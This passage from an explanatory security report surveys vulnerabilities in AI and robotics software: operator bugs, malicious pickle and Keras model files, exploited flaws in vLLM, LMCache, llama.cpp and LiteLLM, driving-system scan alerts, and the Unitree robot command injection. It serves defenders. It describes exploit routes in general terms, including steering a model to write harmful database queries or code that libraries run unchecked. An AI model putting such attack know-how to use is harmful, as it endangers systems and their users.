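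The most common mistake was failing to check a value before using it. The unchecked value was an algorithm's setting in 9.7% of the vulnerabilities, a tensor's number of dimensions in 8.3%, and a tensor's size in 5.9%. The next most common mistakes were failing to release memory (5.5%), accessing memory out of bounds (5.1%) and integer overflow (4.6%).

One TensorFlow flaw was in code for TensorFlow Lite, a version for phones and other small devices, so it could affect a robot. The code read the first element of a list without checking that there was one, and a specially made model file could supply an empty list. The fix took three lines. TensorFlow's CVEs also include a use-after-free in its PNG decoder, although Xiao and colleagues had found no flaws in the framework's own code.

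Other fixes were harder. When OpenCV crashed with an Intel accelerator, the developers first added a check, but this made the program much slower and could produce wrong results, so they had to rewrite the surrounding code. Lai and colleagues also found that for many fixes, developers described the symptom but not the cause, and that few gave instructions for reproducing the problem. A reviewer may need to understand the algorithm, the GPU and a third-party library to tell whether such a fix works.

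### Searching the operators

Ordinary fuzzers test operators poorly because random settings usually break an operator's rules, and the framework rejects them at once. Li and colleagues therefore spent about a month writing down 45 rules for 13 operators. Their tool, GPU-Fuzz, uses a constraint solver to find unusual settings that obey these rules, then runs the operator with them while an Nvidia tool checks for memory errors.

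GPU-Fuzz found 13 new bugs: seven in PyTorch, four in Baidu's PaddlePaddle and two in TensorFlow. Only seven of the 13 were memory access violations. The others stopped the framework or kept the GPU from running the operator. Five of the seven memory violations produced no error message, so a program could continue with corrupted data.

An attacker who controls only the camera image probably couldn't trigger most of these bugs. One of the test programs, for example, set an operator's output width to about 67 million columns. The model's designer normally chooses that width, so the attacker would have to supply the model or change its settings.

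The compiler is another source of bugs. *May the Feedback Be with You!* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) presents FUEL, a fuzzer that uses two language models. One generates small neural networks, and the other analyzes the results to guide the next test. FUEL runs each network with and without the compiler and reports a possible bug if the results differ. The researchers reported 104 new bugs, 98 of them in PyTorch. Developers confirmed 93, and 14 received CVE numbers.

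Some of these CVEs are vulnerabilities only in a loose sense. In one, an incorrect assumption about an index in PyTorch's compiler produced a value of −2.36 instead of −1.78. A wrong number could make a robot steer badly, but an attacker would need a way to exploit the error. In another, TensorFlow's compiler failed to run a convolution that worked without the compiler. That flaw scored 7.5, the same as the flaw in the first section that anyone on the network could use to stop a program. To exploit the TensorFlow flaw, an attacker would have to be able to choose the neural network's layers.

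The language models for 1,000 rounds of testing with FUEL cost only $1.68, so other people could easily find and report many more bugs of this kind.

Both tools find a bug only by running code that triggers it. *Rise From The Ashes* (Yang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) instead used language models to read PyTorch's source code and follow tensors from Python through C++ to the GPU, looking for checks that are missing because each layer relies on another to make them. For example, PyTorch's documentation said that if one input to the EmbeddingBag operator had a single dimension, another input must too. The C++ code relied on this rule without enforcing it. To find the missing check, an analyser has to read both the Python side, where the rule is stated, and the C++ code.

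The method found 31 new bugs, 30 of which the fuzzers in the comparison had missed. PyTorch's developers confirmed 26 of the bugs and accepted 20 of the researchers' fixes. When two search methods find almost entirely different bugs, there are probably many more that neither has found.

### Model files that act as programs

Many developers save a trained model's numerical weights and layer structure with pickle, Python's built-in format for storing objects. A pickle file contains instructions for rebuilding the objects, and those instructions can call Python functions. Loading a pickle file from an untrusted source can therefore run an attacker's code.

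Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues (2025), in *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models*, compared the main ways of sharing models. These are some of them:

| Format | What the file contains | Can loading it run an attacker's code? |
|---|---|---|
| Pickle, used by PyTorch and scikit-learn | Instructions for rebuilding Python objects | Yes, by design |
| PyTorch's "weights only" setting | Numbers and other simple values | PyTorch blocks it, but the user needs the model's code from elsewhere |
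| TensorFlow SavedModel | A network of TensorFlow operators and its weights | Yes, by design |
| Keras in "safe mode" | A text description in JSON, and weights | It shouldn't, but the researchers found ways |
| ONNX | A network built from a limited set of operators | Unlikely |

JSON is a plain text format for data, but Keras used a JSON file to decide which Python code to run. The file named each layer, and Keras imported and called whatever had that name, without checking that it was a layer. An attacker could therefore replace a layer's name with the name of a function that runs operating-system commands. Keras 3.9 fixed this by accepting names only from a list of trusted modules.

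The researchers then got around the fix with Keras's own functions, including one that switched safe mode off. They also found that Keras silently ignored the safe mode setting when it loaded files in an older format. Google's security team at first declined to fix this, saying it "won't treat Keras safe_mode as a security boundary". Keras's developers later fixed it in version 3.11.3.

Digregorio and colleagues found three flaws in Keras and three in Skops, a library for sharing scikit-learn models. All six could let a model file run an attacker's code. Before the study, Keras's current file format had no CVEs and Skops had one. Those short lists probably gave users false confidence, since the researchers found the flaws by reading public source code. Keras has only about a fifteenth as many lines of code as TensorFlow, yet any of its three flaws could let an attacker take over the user's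 account.

One group that monitored Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models, found 91 malicious models in three months. By April 2025, the security company Protect AI had scanned over four million versions of models on the site and flagged 51,700 models as unsafe or suspicious. The large gap between the two counts suggests that most of the flagged models were risky rather than malicious, although the two groups searched differently.

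Scanners also miss attacks. After the first Keras flaw became public, Protect AI added a rule for it, but other scanners on Hugging Face still didn't detect it weeks later. Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues (2026) point out in *Lifecycle-Aware Dynamic Analysis for Secure ML Model Execution* that an attack can also happen after loading, when the model makes a prediction, by misusing ordinary framework functions to read files or connect to a network, for instance. Their tool monitors what a model does to the computer while it loads, trains or runs. It detected every attack they tried, with almost no false alarms on 77,974 real models.

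A robot maker might download a ready-made model that recognises boxes and test it on an office computer. If the file is malicious, the attacker could steal passwords and source code from that computer before the maker has installed anything on a robot.

When loading a file can run code, CVE lists often record the flaw under the project that calls the loading function rather than the project that provides it. PyTorch's developers document that its unrestricted loading mode can run code, so they don't treat this as a flaw in PyTorch. OSV's *lmdeploy vulnerable to Arbitrary Code Execution via Insecure Deserialization in torch.load()* (2026), an entry in a public database of open-source flaws, instead lists the vulnerability under LMDeploy, a program for running language models that loaded files without the recommended "weights only" setting. The entry gives the flaw a score of 8.8.

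### Servers for language models

An AI agent, or a robot that takes spoken orders, may send its requests to a language model on a server. vLLM is a popular program for running such servers. When a model is too large for one machine, vLLM divides the work among several, which must exchange data. Pickle is a convenient way to package Python data for sending, but using it means that an attacker may only need to connect to the right port, instead of having to persuade someone to load a file.

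Two entries from March 2025 describe this mistake in different parts of vLLM. OSV's *vLLM Deserialization of Untrusted Data vulnerability* (2025) concerns a message queue that unpacked any data it received, and has a severity score of 9.8. OSV's *vLLM Allows Remote Code Execution via Mooncake Integration* (2025) has a lower score of 9.0 because the scorer assumed the attacker was already on a neighbouring network and had some access.

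In a third case, vLLM's developers meant to accept connections only at a private address. According to OSV's *GHSA-hjq4-87xh-g4fv*, the PyTorch service they used listened on every network interface, whatever address they gave it. PyTorch's developers said this was intentional, so vLLM's developers worked around it and the flaw was listed under vLLM. A count of PyTorch's CVEs therefore leaves out some of the vulnerabilities that its defaults cause.

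LMDeploy had the same weakness in versions before 0.16.0. It checked that each message was of the expected type, but according to VulnCheck's *LMDeploy Remote Code Execution via Unsafe Pickle Deserialization*, it did so only after pickle had unpacked the message and any harmful code had already run.

In October 2026, the problem turned up in LMCache, which saves a language model's intermediate results so that servers don't have to recalculate them. The Hacker News' *Unpatched Critical LMCache Flaw Lets Unauthenticated Attackers Run Code Remotely* (2026) reported the flaw before there was a fix. OffSeq's *LMCache* (2026), published on 16 October, lists it as fixed in version 0.5.6, where the developers replaced pickle with a format that allows only certain types of data.

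The flaw scored 9.8, but whether attackers could use it depended on the setup. By default, LMCache accepted these messages only from its own machine. People who ran it across several machines often opened the port to the network, which let an attacker take control with a single message. LMCache's official container images (ready-to-run packages) made this worse by running the program with full administrator rights. The new version also changes this.

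LMCache had few listed flaws before this. GitLab's *Advisories for Pypi/Lmcache package* describes an earlier one, in which LMCache reduced the identifier of an image or similar input to a 16-bit number. There are only 65,536 such numbers, so among about 300 pictures there is an even chance that two will share a number. The server might then use results saved for one picture when answering a question about another. An attacker would need local access and a lot of skill to exploit this, but a robot could in principle trigger the error by accident.

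Not all of these flaws let an attacker run code. *vLLM Patches Unauth Memory DoS in 0.25.0* (Ferris, 2026) describes one that let anyone who could reach a vLLM server use up its memory. The attack used vLLM's support for Nemotron-VL, a family of Nvidia models that accept images. If it succeeded, an agent that relies on that server for every decision would be unable to make any.

Attackers have already used a flaw in Ray, a program that spreads work over many machines and had also inherited the Log4j flaw. According to SC Media's *Critical vulnerability in Ray framework allows remote code execution* (2026), a developer running Ray only had to open a malicious web page or see a malicious advertisement, which could then send commands to Ray through the browser. Ray tried to block requests from browsers by checking how they identified themselves, but the check didn't work for Firefox or Safari.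 Accepting connections only from the developer's own machine didn't prevent the attack, because the browser was on that machine.

The flaw, which Ray's developers fixed in version 2.52.0, became public in November 2025. CISA reported attacks in August 2026 and gave federal agencies three days to update, instead of the usual two weeks.

### llama.cpp

llama.cpp runs language models on people's own computers and phones. It is written in C and C++, and many other programs use it, including Ollama and LM Studio. It had 18 CVEs by April 2026, according to *llama.cpp — Vulnerabilities & Security Advisories*. Ten more followed in May, for a total of at least 28.

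Tokarev and Itach (2026) described those ten flaws in *Breaking Local AI Runtimes* and presented them in August at DEF CON 34, a hacking conference. They looked at three places where llama.cpp receives data or commands from other software: its connection to Android apps, its web server and its model files.

The two most serious flaws are in the web server, and both come from a feature that saves memory by removing the model after a set time without requests. If a request arrives just before the deadline, the server may check that the model is loaded and start reading the request while another part of the program deletes the model. The server then uses the model's vocabulary, which is no longer in memory. In tests, the researchers managed to put their own data in its place about once in every 100 attempts. They would have needed further steps to run code this way, though they did run code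 using one of the Android flaws.

The memory-saving feature was added to llama.cpp in December 2025, only about four months before the researchers reported the server flaws. It is optional, and its few new lines of code exposed only the servers that use it to remote attack through these flaws.

Tokarev and Itach began reporting flaws in July 2025. They say llama.cpp's developers closed several of the reports without fixing anything, and that MITRE never assigned CVE numbers. VulnCheck assigned them in May 2026. On 1 June, five of the ten flaws, including both server flaws, were still unfixed in the latest version, so the researchers published their own fixes. Anyone who relied on the CVE list in the ten months before VulnCheck assigned the numbers would have underestimated the risk.

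Code that reads model files has repeatedly had vulnerabilities. llama.cpp uses the GGUF format, which begins with a description of the tensors in the file. Willison's *GGML GGUF File Format Vulnerabilities* noted memory flaws in the code that reads this format, and the developers fixed them in January 2024. In March 2026 the developers published two more flaws, one of which bypassed an earlier fix. In May, Openwall's *Security Advisory* (2026) described several others, including a missing upper limit on a number in the file.

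These flaws resemble the ones in image decoders, but model files contain more numbers that have to agree with each other. SecWest's *AI Security at Scale*, the summary of a conference talk, points out that every number in a file can be valid by itself while the combination is unsafe. For example, a file might describe a tensor of 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns but contain only half a million values. Code that relied on those dimensions without checking them would read far past the end of the data.

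llama.cpp can also share its work with other machines over a network. Red Hat (2026) recorded a flaw in this service that let an attacker read and change the program's memory, because the code skipped its size checks when one field was zero. llama.cpp's developers had already warned users that the service wasn't secure. Version b8492 fixed the flaw.

### GPU software

The largest group of AI-related CVEs concerns GPUs and other hardware. Girnus, Ciancaglini and colleagues searched 330,239 CVE records for *Fault Lines in the AI Ecosystem* and classed 6,086 from 2018 to 2025 as AI-related. They selected records by keyword and checked them with a language model. They work for TrendAI, which sells security products and so benefits if customers worry about AI.

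| Category | CVEs | Share of the 6,086 | High or critical severity |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPU and AI hardware | 3,127 | 51.4% | 18.0% |
| Machine-learning frameworks | 1,624 | 26.7% | 32.9% |
| Language-model tools | 1,243 | 20.4% | 45.1% |
| Model security, including servers | 876 | 14.4% | 40.3% |
| Data pipelines | 755 | 12.4% | 27.0% |
| Agentic AI | 363 | 6.0% | 40.5% |

There are also two smaller categories. A flaw can belong to more than one category, so the eight counts add up to 8,204 and the percentages to more than 100.

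The hardware category includes Nvidia's drivers, which many people also use for games or video editing. Many of the driver flaws would be on the list even if nobody used GPUs for AI. Almost half of the 6,086 flaws had no severity score, and the severity percentages appear to count these as not severe. A category with many unscored flaws would therefore look safer than it is.

Girnus and colleagues found that the most frequent flaws in GPU software were memory errors, such as writing outside a buffer, while those in frameworks were unsafe loading of files and running code from untrusted sources. Only 664 of the flaws, about 11%, had a recorded weakness type, so these patterns may not hold for the rest.

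What an attacker can do with a driver flaw matters more to a robot maker than how many flaws there are. Most of these flaws let an attacker who can already run a program on the machine take over more of it, or break out of a container meant to isolate the program. A malicious model file could let an attacker run that first program, and a driver flaw could then let them take over the rest of the robot's computer, including the software that controls its motors.

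## What has been found in complete driving systems, robots and AI agents?

Static analysers have flagged hundreds of possible flaws in open-source driving systems, and researchers have taken over commercial robots in demonstrations. The best-documented real attacks have targeted the software around AI agents, including some fairly small programs. There is much less evidence that such flaws have led to physical harm.

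### Alerts in three driving systems

In *Unveiling Security Weaknesses in Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025), Cheng, Li and colleagues ran GitHub's CodeQL analyser on 20 releases of Autoware, Apollo and AirSim from July 2018 to March 2024. AirSim is a Microsoft simulator for testing drone and car software. The researchers looked for 37 types of weakness in C++, Python and JavaScript code and found 12.

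About 60% of the alerts were for possible integer overflows, in which a number too large to store wraps round to a small one. Another 16% were for input that the program didn't check properly. The table gives the average number of alerts per release in some of the main parts of each system. CodeQL classes the more serious alerts as errors and the rest as warnings.

| System | Part | Errors | Warnings |
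|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo | Sensor drivers | 7.9 | 63.1 |
| Apollo | RTKLIB, a satellite-positioning library | 14.9 | 54.3 |
| Apollo | Localization (working out the car's position) | 1.9 | 17.3 |
| Apollo | Perception (detecting and tracking objects) | 1.1 | 16.3 |
| AirSim | MavLinkCom, which exchanges messages with drones | 1.0 | 5.2 |
| Autoware | Connection to RTKLIB | 0 | 3.5 |
| Autoware | Perception | 0 | 2.5 |
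| Autoware | Planning | 1.0 | 0 |

In total, Apollo averaged about 200 alerts per release, Autoware about 10 and AirSim about 8.

Cheng and colleagues concluded that the alerts were concentrated in complex code related to perception. They used "perception" broadly, to include sensor drivers, positioning and messages from drones. Apollo's own perception folder had only about a quarter as many alerts as its drivers. More than 60% of the driver alerts were in code for lidar, a sensor that measures distances with laser pulses. Lidar drivers work out the structure of a constant stream of data packets, so their large share of alerts fits the pattern of flaws in decoders and parsers.

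But the researchers didn't measure complexity or count the lines in each module. The drivers may have more alerts per line than the rest of Apollo, or they may just have more lines.

The main counts exclude libraries added when the source code is compiled, but include third-party libraries copied into the project's own repository. One of these, RTKLIB, accounts for about a third of Apollo's alerts.

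Libraries added during the build also brought in many alerts. In Apollo 9.0.0, these libraries produced 51 fewer errors and 11 fewer warnings than before. The drop in errors exceeds the average of about 33 errors per release in Apollo's main counts. In Autoware, the alerts in the build folder disappeared in version 1.0. The researchers attributed these improvements mainly to newer library versions, but they gave no total for inherited alerts, so the share of all alerts that came from libraries is unclear.

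Rebuilding an old release can also hide some of its original flaws. If the release doesn't specify exact library versions, the build may download newer ones than the release's first users had.

Most alerts lasted through several releases. AirSim had two errors and six warnings in all four releases from March 2021 to June 2022. Autoware's alerts changed little for more than six months. Totals could stay the same if new flaws replaced old ones, but two of the researchers also compared a sample of files across versions and found that flaws tended to remain once introduced.

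### What an alert establishes

A CodeQL alert means that code matches a risky pattern. For some patterns, CodeQL also traces how a value from outside the program could reach a dangerous operation. An alert doesn't establish that an attacker can supply the value, that no other check would stop it, or that the car would do anything dangerous as a result.

Autoware checked that a selected region lay inside a camera picture by adding the region's starting column to its width and comparing the sum with the picture's width. If the picture is 1,920 columns wide and a 100-column region starts at column 4,294,967,290, the sum wraps round to 94 in 32-bit arithmetic, so the region passes the check even though it lies far outside the picture. The same mistake caused a buffer overflow in the reference code for SHA-3, a standard method of fingerprinting data. To exploit the mistake in Autoware, an attacker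 would need a way to choose the region's position.

One alert in Apollo concerned code that builds a command to delete a folder. Part of the folder's path comes from a setting called HOME, so a crafted value could add a second command. But someone who can change HOME can often already run commands on the machine, in which case the flaw gives them little more.

Another Apollo alert was for an ordinary bug. The code subtracts the required number of laps from the number completed and checks that the result isn't negative. Because it uses unsigned integers, which can't be negative, the check always passes. With two laps completed out of three, the code would give about 18 quintillion instead of zero.

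Cheng and colleagues reported two issues to Autoware's developers, who fixed both within a month. They also reported four to Apollo's developers, but the study mentions no fixes for those. The researchers treated the developers' response as evidence that the flaws had a tangible effect on driving systems. The fixes show that Autoware's developers agreed the code was wrong, but the researchers didn't test the flaws' effect on a car or in a simulator.

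The number of alerts also depends on the tool. In Haque and colleagues' scan of Apollo, Flawfinder, which looks for risky patterns in C and C++ code, raised 604 alerts, while another analyser, Semgrep, raised 71 in the project's code. Semgrep's most common finding across Apollo, Autoware and openpilot was command injection, in which outside text becomes part of an operating-system command. CodeQL mostly found integer overflows.

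In openpilot, Bandit raised 1,179 alerts in 481 Python files, most of them for mishandling unexpected conditions. Bandit puts every "assert" statement in this category, although programmers often use these statements just to check their own assumptions. A robot maker comparing two driving systems should therefore use the same tool on both and read a sample of the alerts.

### Known flaws in their dependencies

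Haque and colleagues also listed each system's components and checked them against databases of known flaws. This test is closer to the CVE counts in earlier sections because it finds only flaws that someone has already reported.

Apollo had 1,532 components, and the scan found 84 with known vulnerabilities: 10 critical, 35 high, 29 medium and 10 low. The examples the researchers singled out were all JavaScript packages, including three outdated versions of json5. Apollo probably has so many JavaScript packages because its dashboard runs in a web browser. Some may be used only to build the dashboard and never run in a car.

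Semgrep gave a similar total and also allows a comparison with the projects' own code:

| Project | Findings in its own code | Findings in dependencies | Dependencies scanned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo | 71 | 91 | 1,515 |
| openpilot | 57 | 1 | 314 |
| Autoware Core | 7 | 0 | 0 |

Apollo had about five times as many dependencies as openpilot but 91 times as many findings in them. If findings were proportional to dependencies, openpilot would have had about 19 findings. This is only one pair of projects, but it suggests that which packages a project uses and how old they are can matter more than how many it uses.

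Semgrep's count of zero for Autoware Core is not reassuring, because the tool scanned none of the project's dependencies. Autoware uses ROS 2, whose packages list their dependencies in their own format, so Semgrep may not have recognised them. The researchers suggested that the result might reflect a smaller codebase, but scanning no dependencies would also produce a count of zero.

### Robots and drones

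Robots that use ROS 2 run many small programs that send messages to one another. One might publish the positions of boxes while another publishes the speed of the wheels. By default, ROS 2 doesn't check who sends a message, so an attacker who gets onto the robot's network may be able to send a speed command. Users can turn on encryption and identity checks, but many robots run without them. Haque and colleagues also cite research showing exploitable weaknesses in how ROS and ROS 2 separate programs and users.

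A CVE count would mostly leave out this problem, because the design allows messages to be sent without an identity check. A robot with little code and the checks turned off could be easier to take over than a system with much more code and the checks turned on.

Many drones run PX4 or ArduPilot, two open-source autopilots. Both can exchange commands with a ground station using MAVLink, a compact message format. MAVLink's current version can sign messages to prove who sent them, but operators have to turn this on. Three-quarters of the alerts in AirSim were in its MAVLink code.

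PX4 has also had memory errors in the code that reads incoming data. One of them, CVE-2023-47625, was in the code that handles packets from one kind of radio receiver. That code didn't check packet sizes correctly, so a malformed packet could overflow a buffer and make the drone behave unpredictably. Unlike the code with the BMP flaw in the warehouse robot, it reads signals that the drone has to accept in order to fly.

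In September 2025, security researchers Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre published an attack on the Go2, B2, G1 and H1, four-legged and humanoid robots made by the Chinese company Unitree. Owners send these robots the name and password of a Wi-Fi network over Bluetooth. The robots all used the same encryption key, which was already public, and accepted anyone who used it to encrypt the word "unitree". The robots then put the network name and password into a system command without checking them.

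An attacker within Bluetooth range could therefore hide a command in the network details, and the robot would run it with full administrator rights. A compromised robot could then attack others nearby in the same way. The command injection is catalogued as CVE-2025-35027. The attack needed only a small amount of setup code, and none of the flaws was in a neural network or a large framework.

### The software of AI agents

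An AI agent needs a lot of software besides its language model. An orchestration library controls when the agent calls the model and which tools it uses. Connectors link the agent to tools such as a calendar, a database or a code editor. A gateway passes requests to one or more model providers, and a web server receives requests from users or other programs.

Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, studied vulnerabilities in this software and in the tools for training and running language models. They collected reports from January 2023 to October 2024, removed duplicates and irrelevant entries, and analysed the remaining 529 by hand.

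| Type of software | Vulnerabilities | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Applications and front ends | 210 | 39.7% |
| Logging and operations tools | 124 | 23.4% |
| Training frameworks | 67 | 12.7% |
| Orchestration frameworks | 33 | 6.2% |
| Data indexing | 21 | 4.0% |
| Model serving | 21 | 4.0% |
| Gateways | 10 | 1.9% |
| Tools that find documents for a model | 9 | 1.7% |
| Plugins and external tools | 4 | 0.8% |
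| Other | 30 | 5.7% |

The 529 vulnerabilities came from only 75 of the 567 popular projects the researchers started with. The other projects may be safer, or people may not have searched them. Three projects accounted for 26% of the vulnerabilities: AnythingLLM, a chat application, with 49, and the operations tools MLflow and Lunary, with 44 each. llama.cpp had only five, although later searches found many more.

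Wang and colleagues didn't compare the counts with lines of code, so their study can't show whether larger agent programs have more flaws. The types of flaw suggest that what the software does matters a great deal. About a quarter were path traversals, which expose files outside the intended folder. Only six involved reading past the end of a buffer. Most of the projects were in memory-safe languages such as Python and JavaScript, but these languages don't stop a program from opening the wrong file.

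Access control was another common problem. In Lunary, a user removed from an organisation could still read, change or delete its saved prompts with an old login token. A shorter program could have the same flaw if its developers forgot to check whether the token was still valid.

In 28 cases, the software used text from the language model without adequate safeguards. The LangChain orchestration library had a component that used a model to write a database query and then ran the query unchecked. Anyone who could get the model to write a different query could read, change or delete data. A component of LlamaIndex, another library, ran Python code from the model in the same way, which could let an attacker take over the server. Retraining the model wouldn't reliably fix either flaw, because the weakness is in the program that runs the model's output.

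Developers had published fixes for 300 of the 529 vulnerabilities. About 8% of those fixes didn't work, and 34 vulnerabilities came back.

### Attacks on agent software in 2026

Gateways accounted for only 2% of the vulnerabilities in that study, but attackers actively targeted one of them, LiteLLM, in 2026. LiteLLM lets a program use many companies' models through a single interface. Organisations also use it to manage their API keys, the passwords that programs use to access paid services, according to Help Net Security's *LiteLLM vulnerability under active attack, CISA warns (CVE-2026-42271)*. An attacker who breaks into the gateway may therefore get the keys to many services.

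CISA added three LiteLLM flaws to its catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities in less than four months:

- **8 May:** The code that checked API keys let an attacker insert commands into a database query. According to Paganini (2026), in *U.S. CISA adds a flaw in BerriAI LiteLLM*, attackers began using the flaw within days of its disclosure. It scored 9.3, and NVD, the national database, gives federal agencies' deadline as 11 May, three days after the listing.
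- **8 June:** An alert from CISA (2026) announced the addition of a flaw that let attackers run operating-system commands.
- **2 September:** The third flaw was in the login check for tool connections that use MCP (Model Context Protocol), a common standard for linking agents to tools. According to the security company Corgea, LiteLLM had given the same login header two different meanings. Attackers could get past the check and reach the connected tools and the services behind them.

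The September flaw was one of seven that CISA added that day. Another was in Starlette, a small Python library for building web servers. eSecurity Planet's *CISA Adds 7 Exploited Flaws as Attackers Target AI Infrastructure* (2026) links the additions to growing attacks on AI software, but some of the flaws, such as one in SonicWall's security products, have little to do with AI.

Starlette mistakenly used two versions of the same web address. It chose which page to serve from the path in the request, but it rebuilt the full address using the Host header, which the sender can alter. A program's security check often read the rebuilt address, so an attacker could request an administrator's page with a Host header that made the request look like one for a public page. The check would approve the request, and Starlette would serve the administrator's page.

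Only programs that based security decisions on the rebuilt address were vulnerable to this attack. The official record, MITRE's *Starlette has missing Host header validation that poisons request.url.path* (2026), gives the flaw a medium score of 6.5, so a company that fixed only high-severity flaws could have left it in place. Starlette's developers disclosed the flaw on 26 May, 99 days before CISA listed it as exploited.

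GCVE (2026), a vulnerability database that reproduces CISA's catalogue entry, gives 16 September as the deadline. According to the entry, attackers could combine the flaw with the LiteLLM flaw from June. GCVE also lists at least five Red Hat products that included the vulnerable library, among them a server based on vLLM. Starlette has only several thousand lines of code, a tiny share of such a product, but this code handles requests from outsiders.

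Attackers used flaws in other agent software too. ThaiCERT's *CISA Adds Actively Exploited Langflow, N-central, and Apache Tomcat Vulnerabilities to KEV* (2026) reports that a flaw in Langflow, a tool for building agents by connecting blocks on a screen, let attackers run code without an account. In November, CISA added a flaw in GPUStack, which manages the GPUs that run models, to its list of known exploited vulnerabilities (KEV), according to eSecurity Planet's *CISA Adds 4 Exploited Flaws to KEV* (2026).

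These entries are stronger evidence than CodeQL alerts because they record real attacks. They don't give the number of victims or describe what the attackers did. They also can't show that agent software is more dangerous than other software, because attackers may have targeted it only because it was newly popular.

### How autonomy changes the consequences

An autonomous system receives new input all the time, while an ordinary program often waits for someone to open a file or press a button. A camera that takes 30 pictures a second sends about 2.6 million a day through the same decoder. If one picture in 10 million crashes the decoder, one robot's decoder will crash about every four days, even without an attacker. Strangers also have many chances to send something harmful to an AI agent that reads emails and web pages. An attack that works once in 100 independent attempts has a 95% chance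 of working at least once in 300.

An autonomous system can act on its input before anyone notices a problem. A flaw that stops an image decoder in a photo app may only lose a picture, but if a car's perception program takes five seconds to restart at 108 km/h, the car travels 150 metres without its usual view of the road. A backup system might stop the car safely, and isolating the control code could limit what an attacker can do, but both depend on the car's design.

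Haque and colleagues point out that the standard severity score doesn't measure effects like these. It rates the damage to a piece of software, regardless of whether that software plays music or controls the brakes. The main cybersecurity standard for road vehicles, ISO/SAE 21434, therefore requires carmakers to assess threats to the whole vehicle. The researchers warn that this standard doesn't fully cover flaws in inherited libraries, so carmakers also need an up-to-date list of their components.

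The danger with an AI agent comes mostly from its credentials. An agent that can send email, spend money or change code needs passwords or keys to do so. An attacker who takes over the agent's software can use these credentials without having to manipulate the model.

Updates are also harder. A new version of a library can change how long a calculation takes or how it rounds numbers, and either change could affect how a robot moves. Haque and colleagues cite research showing that message delays in ROS 2 already vary under heavy load. Before updating the messaging software, a robot maker would need to check that a stop command still arrives in time.

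That testing gives attackers more time. If a maker releases updates every three months, fixes take about six and a half weeks on average to reach any robot, but attackers were exploiting the first LiteLLM flaw within days.

### Evidence of physical harm

Neither study of driving systems reports a crash or injury caused by an attacker exploiting a software flaw. Both examined source code without attacking a moving vehicle. The agent software in CISA's catalogue runs mainly on servers, where the more likely harm is stolen data or misused accounts.

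Researchers have shown that attackers can take physical control of a machine. In 2015, Charlie Miller and Chris Valasek took over parts of a Jeep through its mobile connection and cut the power to its wheels while a journalist was driving it on a highway. Fiat Chrysler later recalled 1.4 million vehicles. The Jeep wasn't autonomous, and the journalist had agreed to take part. In the Unitree attack, researchers also gained full control of a robot's computer, but they published the attack as a warning.

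The lack of recorded injuries is some evidence that such attacks are rare so far, but there are far fewer autonomous cars and robots than phones or web servers, and criminals can usually make more money by stealing data. Some cases may also go unrecognised. If a perception program crashes just before an accident, investigators may not be able to tell whether an attacker or an ordinary bug caused the crash, especially if the machine didn't save the input that triggered it.

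## How many of the listed flaws can an attacker reach?

In three studies of known flaws in dependencies, only 8% to 29% of the flaws seemed able to affect the program using the dependency. This supports the main objection to counting total lines, that code adds little risk if it never runs on an attacker's input. But the tools that label code unreachable can be badly wrong, and some unused code becomes useful to attackers once they have broken in.

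### Installed, loaded, executed and reachable code

The warehouse robot's software shows the differences between these terms:

- **Installed** code is on the robot's disk. An example is FFmpeg's decoder for a video game animation format.
- **Loaded** code is in the memory of a running program. When the robot's script imports OpenCV, the BMP decoder comes with it.
- **Executed** code runs while the robot does its job, as the JPEG decoder does for every camera frame.
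- **Reachable** code, as defined earlier, is whatever an attacker's input can cause to run.

Code that runs isn't always code an attacker can reach. The function that reads the robot's settings file runs every morning, but a stranger can't normally change that file. An attacker can also reach some code that has never run. If the maker adds a web page for uploading pictures and tests it only with JPEG files, an attacker may be the first person to run the BMP decoder.

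Even a flaw in reachable code may be harmless. In *SCARVA*, Barsch, Nogueira and colleagues (2026) call a program affected only if an attacker's input can reach the flawed code and the program can enter the state that triggers the flaw. Version 1.4.7 of the web server nginx met both conditions when it used a version of OpenSSL with the Heartbleed flaw. Anyone who could connect to a secure page could send a message with a false length, which OpenSSL didn't check.

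The database program MongoDB 8.2.6 includes an old version of the compression library Brotli that has a known flaw. MongoDB's default settings allow only three other compression methods for network messages, so an attacker's data never reaches Brotli. A scanner that only compares version numbers would still flag MongoDB.

### What 15 containers used

Many companies run machine-learning software in containers, which package a program with everything it needs except the kernel. *Machine Learning Systems Are Bloated and Vulnerable* (Zhang, Ahmed and colleagues, 2022) measured how much of 15 such containers went unused. The containers came from TensorFlow, PyTorch and Nvidia, and each had one task, such as training a model or answering requests with a trained one.

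The researchers ran each task and logged its system calls, the requests a program makes to the kernel, for example to open a file. They kept every file that the task used, deleted the rest and checked that the container still worked. They called the deleted files bloat and measured it by size:

- bloat degree = (original size − reduced size) / original size

To find which known flaws remained, Zhang and colleagues then took each CVE found in the original container and checked whether the files it concerned were still there. An ordinary scan would have been misleading, because the scanners, Grype and Trivy, read lists of installed packages, and the researchers' tool could delete those lists as unused.

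Bloat made up 36% to 80% of a container's size, and deleting it removed 66% to 99% of the known CVEs. The table shows six of the 15 containers. BERT and Transformer are language models, ResNet classifies pictures, and Mask R-CNN outlines the objects in them.

| Task | Size before | Size after | Bloat | CVEs before | CVEs after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adapting BERT, PyTorch | 8.52 GB | 1.74 GB | 80% | 390 | 20 |
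| Adapting BERT, Nvidia's TensorFlow package | 11.30 GB | 2.74 GB | 76% | 2,611 | 897 |
| Serving BERT, TensorFlow | 8.43 GB | 2.25 GB | 73% | 887 | 8 |
| Serving ResNet, TensorFlow | 8.43 GB | 3.92 GB | 53% | 887 | 8 |
| Training Transformer, TensorFlow | 6.34 GB | 2.21 GB | 65% | 1,612 | 425 |
| Training Mask R-CNN, TensorFlow | 6.34 GB | 4.04 GB | 36% | 1,612 | 425 |

The 15 containers used only eight different downloads, so they are less varied than the number suggests.

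Deleting bloat did much less about the worst flaws. These totals cover all 15 containers and count a flaw again each time it appears:

| Severity | CVEs before | CVEs after | Removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | 250 | 197 | 21% |
| High | 2,219 | 1,270 | 43% |
| Medium | 11,953 | 2,343 | 80% |
| Low or negligible | 5,555 | 903 | 84% |

Many of the serious flaws were in packages that the tasks needed. One Nvidia container had 218 CVEs in TensorFlow itself, 61 of them high or critical, and any task that trains a TensorFlow model needs that package. A robot maker who deleted every unused file could remove most of the alerts but still have most of the critical ones.

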